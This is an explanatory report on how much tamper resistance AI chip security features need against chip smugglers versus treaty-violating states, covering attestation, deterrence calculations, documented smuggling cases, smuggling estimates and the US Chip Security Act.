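# Chip smugglers and treaty-violating states: how much tamper resistance AI chips need against each

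## Background: what security features on AI chips are meant to prove

AI chips have built-in security features, such as secret keys, start-up checks and signing circuits, that let a distant party confirm which chip is responding and what software it runs. Chip companies developed them to protect customers' data and programs. Policy researchers and some lawmakers now also want to use them to catch chips smuggled past export controls and to show that a state is keeping an international agreement on AI. How much physical attack the features must withstand depends on the use, because a government with its own laboratories can attack a chip in ways that a trading company with a warehouse can't.

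AI chips are data-centre processors, mostly descended from the graphics processor (GPU), that do the enormous number of multiplications needed to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia leads the market, and people often measure computing power in units of its H100 chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of one H100 at about $30,000. A company training a frontier model may need more than 100,000 of them.

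That last figure comes from *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which also gives the basic reason governments look to chips. Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world, but a chip is a physical object that one party can withhold from another. Very few companies can make AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

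Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. Satellites reliably spot sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, though they may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count in which the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But between hundreds of thousands and millions of the remaining chips have no known owner.

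### The export job and the treaty job

The United States already restricts sales of its best AI chips, above all to China, and its Bureau of Industry and Security has to find out whether exported chips stay where the licence allows. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced a software check on 30 November 2026. "Neocloud" companies outside the United States, which rent out AI computing, must run its Fleet Intelligence tool to check for smuggling and diversion. Congress has not yet required such checks by law. The Chip Security Act was still a bill in mid-November, when *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) listed it among the candidates for inclusion in the annual defence act.

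AI treaties and the use of chip security features to verify them are both still proposals. Baker and colleagues consider rules such as a cap on the number of operations used to train a model, or a requirement to run certain safety tests before wide release. One state (the "prover") would have to convince another state or an international body (the "verifier") that its data centres had complied. Baker and colleagues find plausible ways to do this, some inside the chip and some outside it, but say that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have never been seriously tested.

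*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an early and influential proposal from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls for using security features on chips to enforce export controls in the near term and to support international agreements later. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, likewise see export controls as a chance to test methods that a treaty could use. Methods tested on exports will suit a treaty only to the extent that both uses face similar attackers.

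### From a secret key to a signed report

A serial number on a label is weak evidence because the label can be put on a dummy. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme included filling a site with dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, so that inspectors would mistake them for the servers that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and then switching on a sample of chips for a cryptographic check, which a dummy cannot pass.

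The check relies on digital signatures. Each chip has a private key, which is a secret number, and a matching public key, which anyone may know. The chip computes a signature from a message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can test whether the signature fits the message, and nobody can feasibly produce a signature that does without the private key. A valid signature therefore proves only that the signer had the private key. Any assurance that the signer is an unmodified chip has to come from the way the hardware stores and uses the key.

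Nvidia publishes little about how its chips do this. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the H100's procedure by intercepting traffic between the chip and its drivers and comparing it with Nvidia's patents. A simplified version of the procedure follows.

1. During manufacture Nvidia burns a different secret key into tiny fuses on each chip. Only one small security processor on the chip can read it. Nvidia also signs a certificate vouching for the matching public key. The fused key and the read-only program that runs first at power-on form the *root of trust*, the small part of the chip on which all its other security checks depend.
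2. At power-on the chip goes through *secure boot*. The read-only program checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) and starts it only if the signature is valid. That piece checks the one after it, and so on up the chain.
3. The chip computes a hash of its firmware, a short fingerprint that comes out differently if even one bit changes. It mixes the hash with the fused secret to derive a second key pair for signing reports, and uses the original key to certify the new one.
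4. On request, the chip produces a report with 64 records, each containing a hash of some component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting, and signs it. This is *remote attestation*: a signed statement about the chip's identity and the software on it.
5. The checker follows the certificates back to Nvidia, using its own copy of Nvidia's top-level certificate in case the machine's drivers have supplied a false one. It asks an Nvidia server whether any certificate has been revoked. Then it tests the signature on the report, downloads Nvidia's list of correct hashes and compares them one by one. A single mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

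According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips release the keys for a protected session only after the whole chain has been verified.

Neither job can stop there. Attestation identifies a chip and its firmware and, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes, gives no information about where the machine is. For the export job a server at a known place therefore sends the chip a fresh message and times the signed reply. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres. (It may come from much nearer, since networks are slow.)

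Verifying a treaty requires a record of what the chips computed. Baker and colleagues propose that approved firmware issue signed certificates stating which code and data produced a given model. The certificates would also have to cover every training run, since a state could otherwise sign truthful statements about its permitted runs and leave out a forbidden one. Their scheme therefore relies heavily on secure boot, which allows only approved firmware to run. If that firmware always logs the chip's work, the chip cannot do any unrecorded computation.

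### What a copied key, replaced firmware or an altered circuit would do

If a smuggler copied the private key out of an H100 and loaded it onto an ordinary server in the country named on the licence, the server could answer every location check promptly and with a valid signature while the chip worked in a data centre somewhere else. O'Gara and colleagues write that an attacker would have to extract the key to pass a timing check from farther away than the measured delay allows. A state with copied keys could also sign a false history of what its chips had computed. Both forgeries would pass every step of the checking procedure, and Nvidia could revoke the certificate only if someone discovered the copy. Keys can also be copied before the chip is sold, which is why O'Gara and colleagues prefer a key that the chip generates itself to one that a factory generates outside the chip, copies in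 and then deletes.

Replaced firmware is a lesser problem as long as secure boot works, because the chip won't start it. But if the attacker finds a flaw in the read-only program at the bottom of the chain, the chip will run the attacker's code with its genuine key, and that code can fill the report with the hashes the checker expects. Manufacturers can't fix such a flaw with an update, as they can with some firmware, because read-only memory can't be rewritten in chips already sold. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

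An altered circuit is harder still to detect remotely. An attacker could open the package and reroute a few wires so that the chip counts only half of its arithmetic operations. The signed total would be wrong even though the key never left the chip, the firmware is Nvidia's own and all the hashes match. Remote attestation measures software and settings, and relies on the silicon being unchanged since it left the factory.

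### The owner as attacker

For most of its history, chip security has protected the chip's user. O'Gara and colleagues describe its traditional purpose as guarding against people who want to infer a user's secrets, take over a running program or steal intellectual property. Export controls and treaties reverse this, because the person with the motive to defeat the protection is now the chip's owner, who has physical access to it and can take as long as he likes.

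Some consumer devices already have security features meant to restrict their owners. CNAS points to the iPhone, whose on-chip mechanisms stop unauthorised applications from being installed, and to multiplayer games that use a security chip in the player's own computer to prevent cheating. Phone owners responded by "jailbreaking" their phones, which means getting round secure boot. Baker and colleagues cite a finding that this was common until the mid-2010s and that publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone years without an update. So manufacturers can get better at resisting owners, at least when the owners are hobbyists working mostly with software.

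Nvidia's own design is also meant to withstand some physical tampering. Its "confidential computing" mode, which includes the H100 procedure above, protects a cloud customer from the company that operates the machine. Gu and colleagues explain that Nvidia assumes this operator may tap the connection between processor and GPU, install different firmware, or unplug the GPU and move it. Nvidia excludes opening the chip package to probe the wiring or memory inside, on the grounds that this is technically hard and likely to destroy the chip. That seems a fair assumption for a cloud company tempted to spy on a customer, but it is a much worse one for an owner with thousands of identical chips, who can ruin some of them while learning how to open the rest.

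CNAS concluded in 2024 that commercial versions of these features were generally not designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. O'Gara and colleagues agree and add that today's protected execution areas are unsuited to untrusted operators or to use without inspections. They also sort settings by how much attackers will spend and whether the attackers mind being caught.

### Terms for protection against tampering

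Writers on the subject use "tamper-proof" and related terms loosely. For the cameras that would watch over a monitored data centre, Koopmanschap and Barten write "tamper-proof" where Baker and colleagues write "tamper-evident", which is a very different requirement. O'Gara and colleagues define the terms separately. They use *anti-tamper* as the general term for any measure that makes physical tampering with hardware more difficult. The everyday examples here are not part of their definitions.

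- *Tamper-proof* measures make tampering impossible "within the capabilities and budget of any relevant threat actor". A bank vault is tamper-proof if the only people to worry about are customers in the lobby during opening hours.
- *Tamper-resistant* measures make tampering more expensive, putting it "beyond the budgets of some attackers but not all relevant ones". A good bicycle lock defeats a thief with hand tools and gives way to one with an angle grinder.
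- *Tamper-evident* measures do not prevent tampering, but they mean that an inspector "can quickly and cheaply notice if an attack has happened". The foil seal under the cap of a medicine bottle works this way.
- *Tamper-respondent* measures are "taken in response to detected tampering", such as deleting keys when someone opens the enclosure. Some cash-transport cases spray ink over the banknotes if a robber forces the lid.

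The definitions of tamper-proof and tamper-resistant depend on who the attacker is. The same chip package could be tamper-proof against resellers and front companies but only tamper-resistant against a national laboratory. Tamper evidence depends on an inspector examining the chip. Baker and colleagues include this in their minimum requirement for a treaty, under which secure boot must be at least tamper-evident and, unless it is also tamper-proof, the inspecting side must examine chips at random.

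## What makes one adversary harder to resist than another

Strength covers several separate capabilities, and an attacker can have a lot of one and little of another. Attackers also differ in how much they fear being caught. A government able to open any chip may leave its chips alone because an inspector is due next week, while a front company with basic tools and no inspections to worry about can tamper freely.

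### What an attacker has, needs and fears

How hard an attacker is to resist depends partly on how much it would spend on tampering, which may be a small part of its wealth. A company with 100,000 H100s has paid about $3 billion for them, so it could afford to ruin a few hundred and hire specialists if it expected enough in return.

Attacks differ in the skill and equipment they require. Some require only the skill to find a flaw in the firmware. Others need an electron microscope to image the circuit, or a focused ion beam, which can rewire a finished chip by removing or depositing material. O'Gara and colleagues report that both instruments are getting cheaper, and that chipmakers' methods for diagnosing faulty chips also help attackers. A chip that can resist small laboratories when it is new may not resist them for its whole working life.

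An attacker with time can practise. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya points out that a state can secretly test attacks on a replica of the verification equipment, then use only the reliable ones on the real equipment.

Chip owners have physical access to their chips, but not always in private. A smuggler can work on a chip alone in a warehouse. In Cankaya's scheme, the inspecting side would continuously monitor who enters a data centre and which devices they touch, so the owner could not open a chip unobserved.

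Some states, but few smugglers, have influence over the supply chain. In *Part II* of a series on security hardware for AI chips, Petrie and Aarne (2025) warn that states subject to a treaty may help design and make the hardware that checks their compliance. Such a state might steer the design of an enclosure to make it weak against a particular kind of laser attack. A weakness planted at the design stage is present in every unit, whereas an attacker who opens packages has to start again with each chip.

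The number of chips an attacker must defeat depends on the goal. Petrie and Aarne observe that stealing sensitive data might take a single compromised device, while escaping a licensing scheme might take thousands or millions. Smugglers can also need to defeat many chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, according to CNAS's announcement of the working paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Each H100 has its own secret key, so making all of those chips pass a location check from the wrong country would require copying a different key out of each one.

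An attacker's aversion to being caught, meaning what they stand to lose if someone discovers the tampering, limits which attacks they can use. An attacker who needs the chip to look untouched afterwards can't use a method that leaves a hole in the package, however well the method works.

### Three ways of sorting attackers

O'Gara and colleagues take their sorting of adversaries from the 2024 proposal by CNAS, which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote. It has three classes:

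- In *minimally adversarial* contexts attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery.
- In *covertly adversarial* contexts they will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid being caught.
- In *openly adversarial* contexts they will spend very significant resources and are "indifferent to this being discovered".

"Adversary" here means anyone trying to get round the mechanism, including an ordinary company evading a regulation. CNAS concludes that the defences needed depend on the context. Tamper evidence could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware, and full tamper-proofing would reduce the need for those visits.

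Across the three classes, attackers who spend more are less afraid of discovery. Many real attackers probably fit this pattern, but none of the classes covers an attacker who spends little and doesn't care whether the tampering shows. A smuggler whose chips have already reached the buyer is often in that position.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) matches each type of attacker to the attacks it could realistically carry out. Commercial actors mostly attack the logic by modifying firmware where secure boot is weak, disguising forbidden work as something else, or exploiting mistakes in the code that checks licences. Well-resourced non-state groups can add selective physical attacks with equipment that anyone can buy. They might infer a secret key from small variations in a chip's power use, or disturb its voltage just as it checks a licence. Nation-states have failure-analysis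 laboratories and can open chip packages, probe the wiring and edit circuits.

Ansari argues that it would be uneconomical for a state to tamper with thousands of chips one at a time, and that the more serious danger from states is a backdoor that affects a whole production run. Ansari's threat analysis doesn't include the cost figures needed to support the first claim. Ansari says protection against commercial and non-state attackers should make circumvention cost more than compliance, while protection against states should leave evidence that inspectors can find later, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the diversion of nuclear material without being able to prevent it.

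Neither standard fits smuggling well. A forbidden buyer can comply only by going without the chip, so circumvention has to cost more than the chip is worth to him, which may be far more than a licence fee. Evidence of tampering left on the chip is useless if the chip is in a country that admits no inspectors. The commercial tier also ranges from small resellers to AI companies with billions of dollars of hardware.

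Petrie and Aarne sort by what the hardware is for. They propose an addition to AI chips called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, which combines a small processor that checks the chip's work with an enclosure that guards against tampering. They consider four uses:

- *Domestic oversight.* The adversary is an AI company that will cheat if it can do so unnoticed. The risk of whistleblowers keeps the group small, although dozens of employees took part when Volkswagen rigged its cars to pass emissions tests.
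- *Treaty verification.* The adversaries are states, which might assign hundreds of specialists. Petrie and Aarne still class them as covert, because a state willing to break the rules openly would leave nothing to verify.
- *Treaty enforcement.* The hardware is supposed to hold a state to its promises about future use. The state may one day break them openly and set thousands of experts to work on disabling the hardware throughout its stock of chips.
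- *Defence of AI systems.* The attacker is an outsider or a rogue employee who wants to steal a model, and one compromised device might be enough.

Petrie and Aarne hold that tamper evidence is enough for verification, as long as nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. Enforcement, which has to guarantee how a chip will be used in the future, also needs a tamper response that permanently disables the chip before an attacker can bypass the rules or extract the keys.

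| Classification | What it sorts by | Place of a smuggler | Place of an inspected state |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Spending and indifference to discovery, rising together | No clear place: low spending, indifferent to marks on the chip | Covertly adversarial while it stays in the treaty |
| Ansari | Type of attacker and the attacks within its reach | Commercial or non-state, depending on the network's means | Nation-state |
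| Petrie and Aarne | Purpose of the hardware | Not among the four uses | Treaty verification or treaty enforcement |

Petrie and Aarne consider hardware secure enough if it helps make cheating not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances, even if it can't withstand every attack. Intelligence work, random inspections and rewards for whistleblowers also count towards this deterrence. This seems the right kind of standard, but "most actors" is a weak assurance for a treaty among two or three leading AI powers, where one successful cheat could defeat the purpose of the agreement.

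### When the risk of being caught is enough

The idea of a covert adversary comes from cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) studied procedures that let several parties compute a joint result without revealing their private data to each other. Cryptographers had usually assumed either that everyone follows the procedure while trying to learn what they can from it, or that cheats will do anything. Procedures designed for the first case were too weak for many uses, and those designed for the second were mostly too slow. Aumann and Lindell proposed a middle case, common in business and diplomacy, in which people are willing to cheat but can't accept the embarrassment of being caught.

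The *deterrence factor*, written ε, measures protection on a scale from 0 to 1. If a strategy would cheat successfully with probability q, the honest parties must catch the cheat with probability at least ε × q. In one procedure, one party prepares ten encrypted copies of the computation, and the other chooses nine to open and check before using the tenth. Someone who corrupts a single copy escapes only if that copy stays closed, so ε is about 0.9. Cheating can still succeed, but the check deters anyone who minds being caught and takes much less work than full protection.

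Aumann and Lindell say that a cheat may weigh the risk of being caught against the benefit, and they leave that weighing to whoever uses their definition. Cankaya, crediting them, puts it as a rule. Let p be the probability of detection, C the cost of being caught and G the gain from cheating. The risk deters cheating when

p × C > G.

Suppose an inspected state values a forbidden training run at $20 billion and has a 25% chance of being caught (both numbers are invented). The rule then requires C to exceed $80 billion, since a quarter of $80 billion is $20 billion.

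This assumes that the state keeps its gain even if it is caught. Aumann and Lindell remark that robbing banks would be more tempting if robbers who were caught could keep the money, and under their strictest definition a cheat who is caught gains nothing. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a paper about false reports in supply chains, analyzes both cases. If the state loses its gain when caught, it has a 75% chance of gaining $20 billion, worth $15 billion on average, and a 25% chance of paying C. Any C above $60 billion is then enough to deter it.

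| Probability of detection | Cost needed if the cheat keeps the gain | Cost needed if the cheat loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $400 billion | $380 billion |
| 25% | $80 billion | $60 billion |
| 50% | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| 90% | $22.2 billion | $2.2 billion |

The two columns hardly differ at low probabilities but differ tenfold at high ones, so it matters a good deal whether inspectors find the tampering before or after the training run ends. Once a model is finished, its owner can copy and hide the file, and inspectors can't be sure of confiscating it.

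Detection also has to convince people. Aumann and Lindell give the example of someone who should toss a fair coin but makes it come up 1 twice as often as 0. No single toss proves the cheating, so they require that honest parties be able to identify cheating in each individual run. Cankaya describes the same difficulty in a data centre, where a hash that fails to match might mean an attack, a stray cosmic ray or a bug in the checking software. If the state can explain away half of the incidents, the effective probability of detection in the earlier example falls from 25% to 12.5%, and the necessary cost doubles to $160 billion. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to look for this kind of cover, perhaps by exploiting firmware flaws that could pass for accidents, or by tampering only with a few devices that they can plausibly report as lost.

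The gain from cheating, G, isn't fixed either. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes the incentives to cheat on a treaty restricting superintelligence as extreme, especially for states that believe others are already cheating. That belief raises G because a state expects to fall behind if it complies. The state may also lose less by being caught, since a treaty that seems to be collapsing is worth less to its members.

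The rule helps in reasoning about deterrence, but its dollar figures shouldn't be taken literally for states. *ECO/CPO-DAG* assumes a single decision by a party that cares only about the average outcome, and notes that repeated dealings and risk aversion would strengthen deterrence. In a treaty, much of C is lost trade, retaliation or a renewed arms race, and a government may doubt that its rivals would follow through.

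### Smugglers and treaty parties on the same scale

The rule leaves out what the attack itself costs. If A stands for that cost, and the cheat keeps the gain, cheating stops paying when

A + p × C > G.

Tamper resistance raises A, the cost of the attack, while tamper evidence raises p, the chance of detection, provided inspectors look for it. In the example above, forcing the state to spend $1 billion on defeating the hardware would reduce the necessary cost of being caught only from $80 billion to $76 billion. Raising the chance of detection from 25% to 50% would halve it. If no inspector will ever see a smuggler's chip, marks on the package add nothing to p, and deterrence depends almost entirely on A. If a forbidden buyer will pay an extra $10,000 for each working chip (another invented figure), the attack has to cost more than $10,000 a chip to deter the smuggler.

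This supports the view that the two adversaries differ in two ways. The smuggler has little money and skill, while the inspected state has plenty of both. But the state must hide its tampering from the inspectors it hosts, whereas the smuggler doesn't have to worry about anyone examining the chip. Both descriptions need some qualification.

Smugglers want to avoid arrest and to keep the seller believing that the chips are where the licence says. The dummy servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme were there only to maintain that belief. A smuggler therefore needs to hide that a chip is missing, but not that it has been tampered with. Location checks and headcounts at the licensed site can still catch him, as can an inspection after he has opened a chip but before he ships it. After that, only the chip's own defences protect it.

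A treaty-violating state has to hide its tampering only where inspectors go. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, making sure that new chips enter such facilities, and finding existing chips hidden elsewhere. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. The state's main worry at a hidden site is that someone will find the building, since nobody can inspect the chips until then. If those chips need a licence to run, the state can attack that mechanism as openly as any smuggler could, and with much better equipment.

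### Cases that fit neither description

A smuggler who knows nothing about chips may supply a state laboratory that has money, instruments and time, and that works out of sight of foreign inspectors. In CNAS's terms this is an openly adversarial setting, and it arises under ordinary export controls without any treaty. The laboratory needs only some of the smuggled chips to develop a method of defeating their protections. If the method needs only cheap tools and modest skill, it can spread to people who could never have invented it. Designers of export-control features therefore have to consider the most capable organisation that might receive a chip, rather than the typical smuggler, and how much of its work others would have to repeat for each further chip.

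*A state about to leave the treaty.* A government that plans to announce its withdrawal next month has little reason to fear exposure. C falls towards zero, and no probability of detection can make up for that. If the treaty used the hardware only to verify past behaviour, the state doesn't need to tamper with anything, since it can expel the inspectors and run whatever it likes. Koopmanschap and Barten regard cutting the power to a monitored facility as a reliable last resort, but this also depends on the host allowing the power to stay off. Only a mechanism that stops the chips from working without permission would still constrain the state, and it would have to survive an attack by an owner who no longer cares whether the tampering is visible.

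A state that plans to leave the treaty could develop its attack in secret while still a member. It could work on replicas, or on a few chips it had reported as lost, while the rest of its stock passed every inspection. By the day it withdrew, it would have a finished method and could use it openly. A long period of apparent compliance is therefore poor evidence that enforcement hardware would withstand an attack.

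*A company that cheats without its government's knowledge* has private access to its own chips between inspections and perhaps a large budget, but it has to hide from its own government as well as from foreign inspectors. It can trust only a few employees, and the domestic authorities can search its offices, question its staff and read its accounts. This is Petrie and Aarne's domestic oversight case, but under a treaty. Such a company is easier to deal with than a cheating state, as long as its government really wants to find out about the cheating.

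Inspectors who discover an altered chip may not be able to tell who ordered the work. Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which a government and all its companies act together. A government that had ordered the cheating would have a strong incentive to blame a rogue company, and if others believed it, the company would bear most of the consequences. A treaty could remove this excuse by holding each state responsible for tampering by its companies, which would also give honest governments a reason to police them.

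## The chip smuggler and the buyer

No AI treaty exists yet, so no state has violated one. Chip smuggling, however, is documented in indictments, plea deals and press investigations of the markets where the chips end up. Most of this evidence concerns boxes and paperwork, which fits the view that smugglers have few technical means. Much less of it concerns the people who finally receive the chips.

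### What prosecutors say the smugglers did

In the biggest case, the one with the dummy servers, US authorities charged three people connected with Super Micro on 19 March 2026. California Insider's *US Charges Supermicro Cofounder, 2 Workers With Sending Nvidia Chips to China* identifies them as a co-founder who sat on the board and held a senior business development post, the company's general manager in Taiwan, and a contractor.

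Prosecutors say that two of the defendants got executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers with advanced Nvidia chips, supposedly for the firm's own use. According to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, the servers went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm then repackaged them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

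The alleged conspirators also used false documents and messages to hide the scheme, according to Fox News. Rubenfeld (2026), in *Deception, 'dummy servers' enabled Supermicro AI diversion scheme, US alleges*, reports that they repeatedly deceived both corporate compliance staff and US export officials. Vozpópuli's *Three people have been charged in a scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that someone used a hair dryer to move labels onto the dummy servers for the staged audits.

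*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that the indictment's figure for servers that went on to China is about $510 million, which covers only sales in a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. The true total is probably much higher. News reports often give it as $2.5 billion, but that is the value of everything Company-1 bought from about 2024 onwards. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes prosecutors as saying that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went to China, so Epoch AI counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion as smuggled.

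Other cases follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. In a second indictment that March, prosecutors accused two US citizens and a Hong Kong national of planning to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia told CRN (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*) that the group had failed its customer checks and received no GPUs from it. Fortune (2025) reported in November the arrest of four men over chips that travelled from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand to China. The best-established figure may be the 1,776 H100s in the case of a company called Hao Global, since it comes from a plea deal. Epoch AI lists those chips as believed to have reached China.

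None of these accounts describes anyone opening a chip, copying a key or replacing firmware. But the smugglers had no reason to try, because an H100 without a location check works as well in Shenzhen as in Kuala Lumpur, and a hair dryer was enough to get past the inspections they faced. Prosecutors can also describe only the smugglers who get caught. So the cases show that smuggling has not required technical skill, but they don't show how much skill smugglers could find if they needed it.

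Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that US officials had secretly put tracking devices in shipments they considered high-risk. Smugglers have probably noticed this new method. Repacking the chips removes any tracker in the box, but it doesn't remove a check that uses the chip's own key.

### How many chips get through

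Epoch AI estimates the volume of smuggled chips in two ways. One starts from public allegations, which cover about 157,000 chips. Epoch AI converts these into H100-equivalents by the speed of their 8-bit arithmetic, so an older A100 counts as about a third of an H100 and a newer B200 as more than two. The total is about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this to account for claims that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, and raises it to account for undetected smuggling.

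The estimate depends heavily on that last step. Epoch AI's central guess is that a quarter of diverted computing power is detected, which means multiplying the detected amount by four. Its plausible range for the detection rate runs from 10% to 80%, which would mean multiplying by anything from 10 to 1.25. The guess draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smuggling resembles either.

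The other method estimates sales in China's grey market. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which might be anywhere from 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI combines them into an estimate of 660,000, about a third of China's computing power.

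The analyst Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk made a lower estimate. The ranges in brackets are 90% confidence intervals.

| Estimate for 2024 and 2025 | Physical chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

Smuggling estimates use different units, which are easy to confuse. A widely used figure of "over 450,000" smuggled chips fits Epoch AI's count of physical chips, while ChinaTalk's 452,000 measures computing power. The physical count matters more for tampering because each chip has its own key.

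The two estimates share a source, so their rough agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be. ChinaTalk projected its figure from the CNAS estimate for 2024 by Grunewald and Fist, and Epoch AI took much of its dealer method from the same work. The allegations are also concentrated, with Super Micro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, accounting for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged H100-equivalents. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, of which Nvidia found about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, and C4ADS (2026) reports that some of Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have Chinese ties, but nobody has proved that the chips were diverted. If Megaspeed could account for its chips, the total of known allegations would fall by more than a third.

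Even the low end of the ranges is roughly 200,000 chips in two years. A protection that takes days of work to defeat on each chip would therefore hinder smugglers a good deal, even if a specialist could always defeat it on a single chip.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

US House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). That version gives the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered AI chip that goes abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques feasible when the Act becomes law.

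In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered the measure as an addition to the annual defence bill. The text of Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) drops "maximum extent practicable" and ties the requirement to whatever the Commerce Department recommends to Congress. Neither wording sets a level of resistance to tampering. Huizenga's text accepts four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
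- periodic statements that all chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company or another body the Secretary trusts, where a US company keeps continuous control of the chips;
- location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted server, using software or firmware;
- any other method that the Secretary decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The Secretary may choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. For example, a data centre in one country might only have to admit auditors, while chips in another might have to respond to a server.

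The Commerce Department would have 210 days to report to Congress, 270 days to propose rules and a year to make them final. Within two years it would have to assess improvements, including ways to prevent tampering, and estimate what it would cost an attacker to defeat them "at-scale". It could then take up to two more years to require any improvements. A law enacted this December might therefore not require better protection until the end of 2030. The original bill allowed only 180 days for the first mechanisms (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

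Rehman also complains that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. The staged audits in the Super Micro case support this concern.

Huizenga's text also says that it does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence (which would stop a chip working outside a permitted area), or location technology that needs physical changes to hardware. For location checks, the first rules would therefore have to rely on the keys and secure boot that chips already have. The estimate of what large-scale tampering costs would help show whether these are good enough, but it could arrive a year after the rules took effect.

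The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said otherwise in private. Newsroom America reports their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm the account.

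Foster's recollection is weak evidence, but Nvidia has since told its neocloud customers abroad to run tracking software, so it presumably considers tracking feasible. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) expects the cost to private companies to stay under the legal threshold for such mandates. Foster's account doesn't address whether a determined owner could fool the tracking.

The bill is now close to becoming law. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), House and Senate leaders have agreed to put it in the defence bill with two other chip measures, and on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. The leaders had not yet released the final text, so details could still differ from Huizenga's version. Also on 3 December, Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers are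 getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

### How a smuggler could answer a location check

The most thorough study of these mechanisms is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in October 2026 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise explains in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that they judged whether five groups of methods are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The groups were physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation.

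Only physical inspections and timed replies passed. Every other method, including satellite positioning, failed on security. The CSET researchers also simulated more than 10 million combinations of circumstances, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies.

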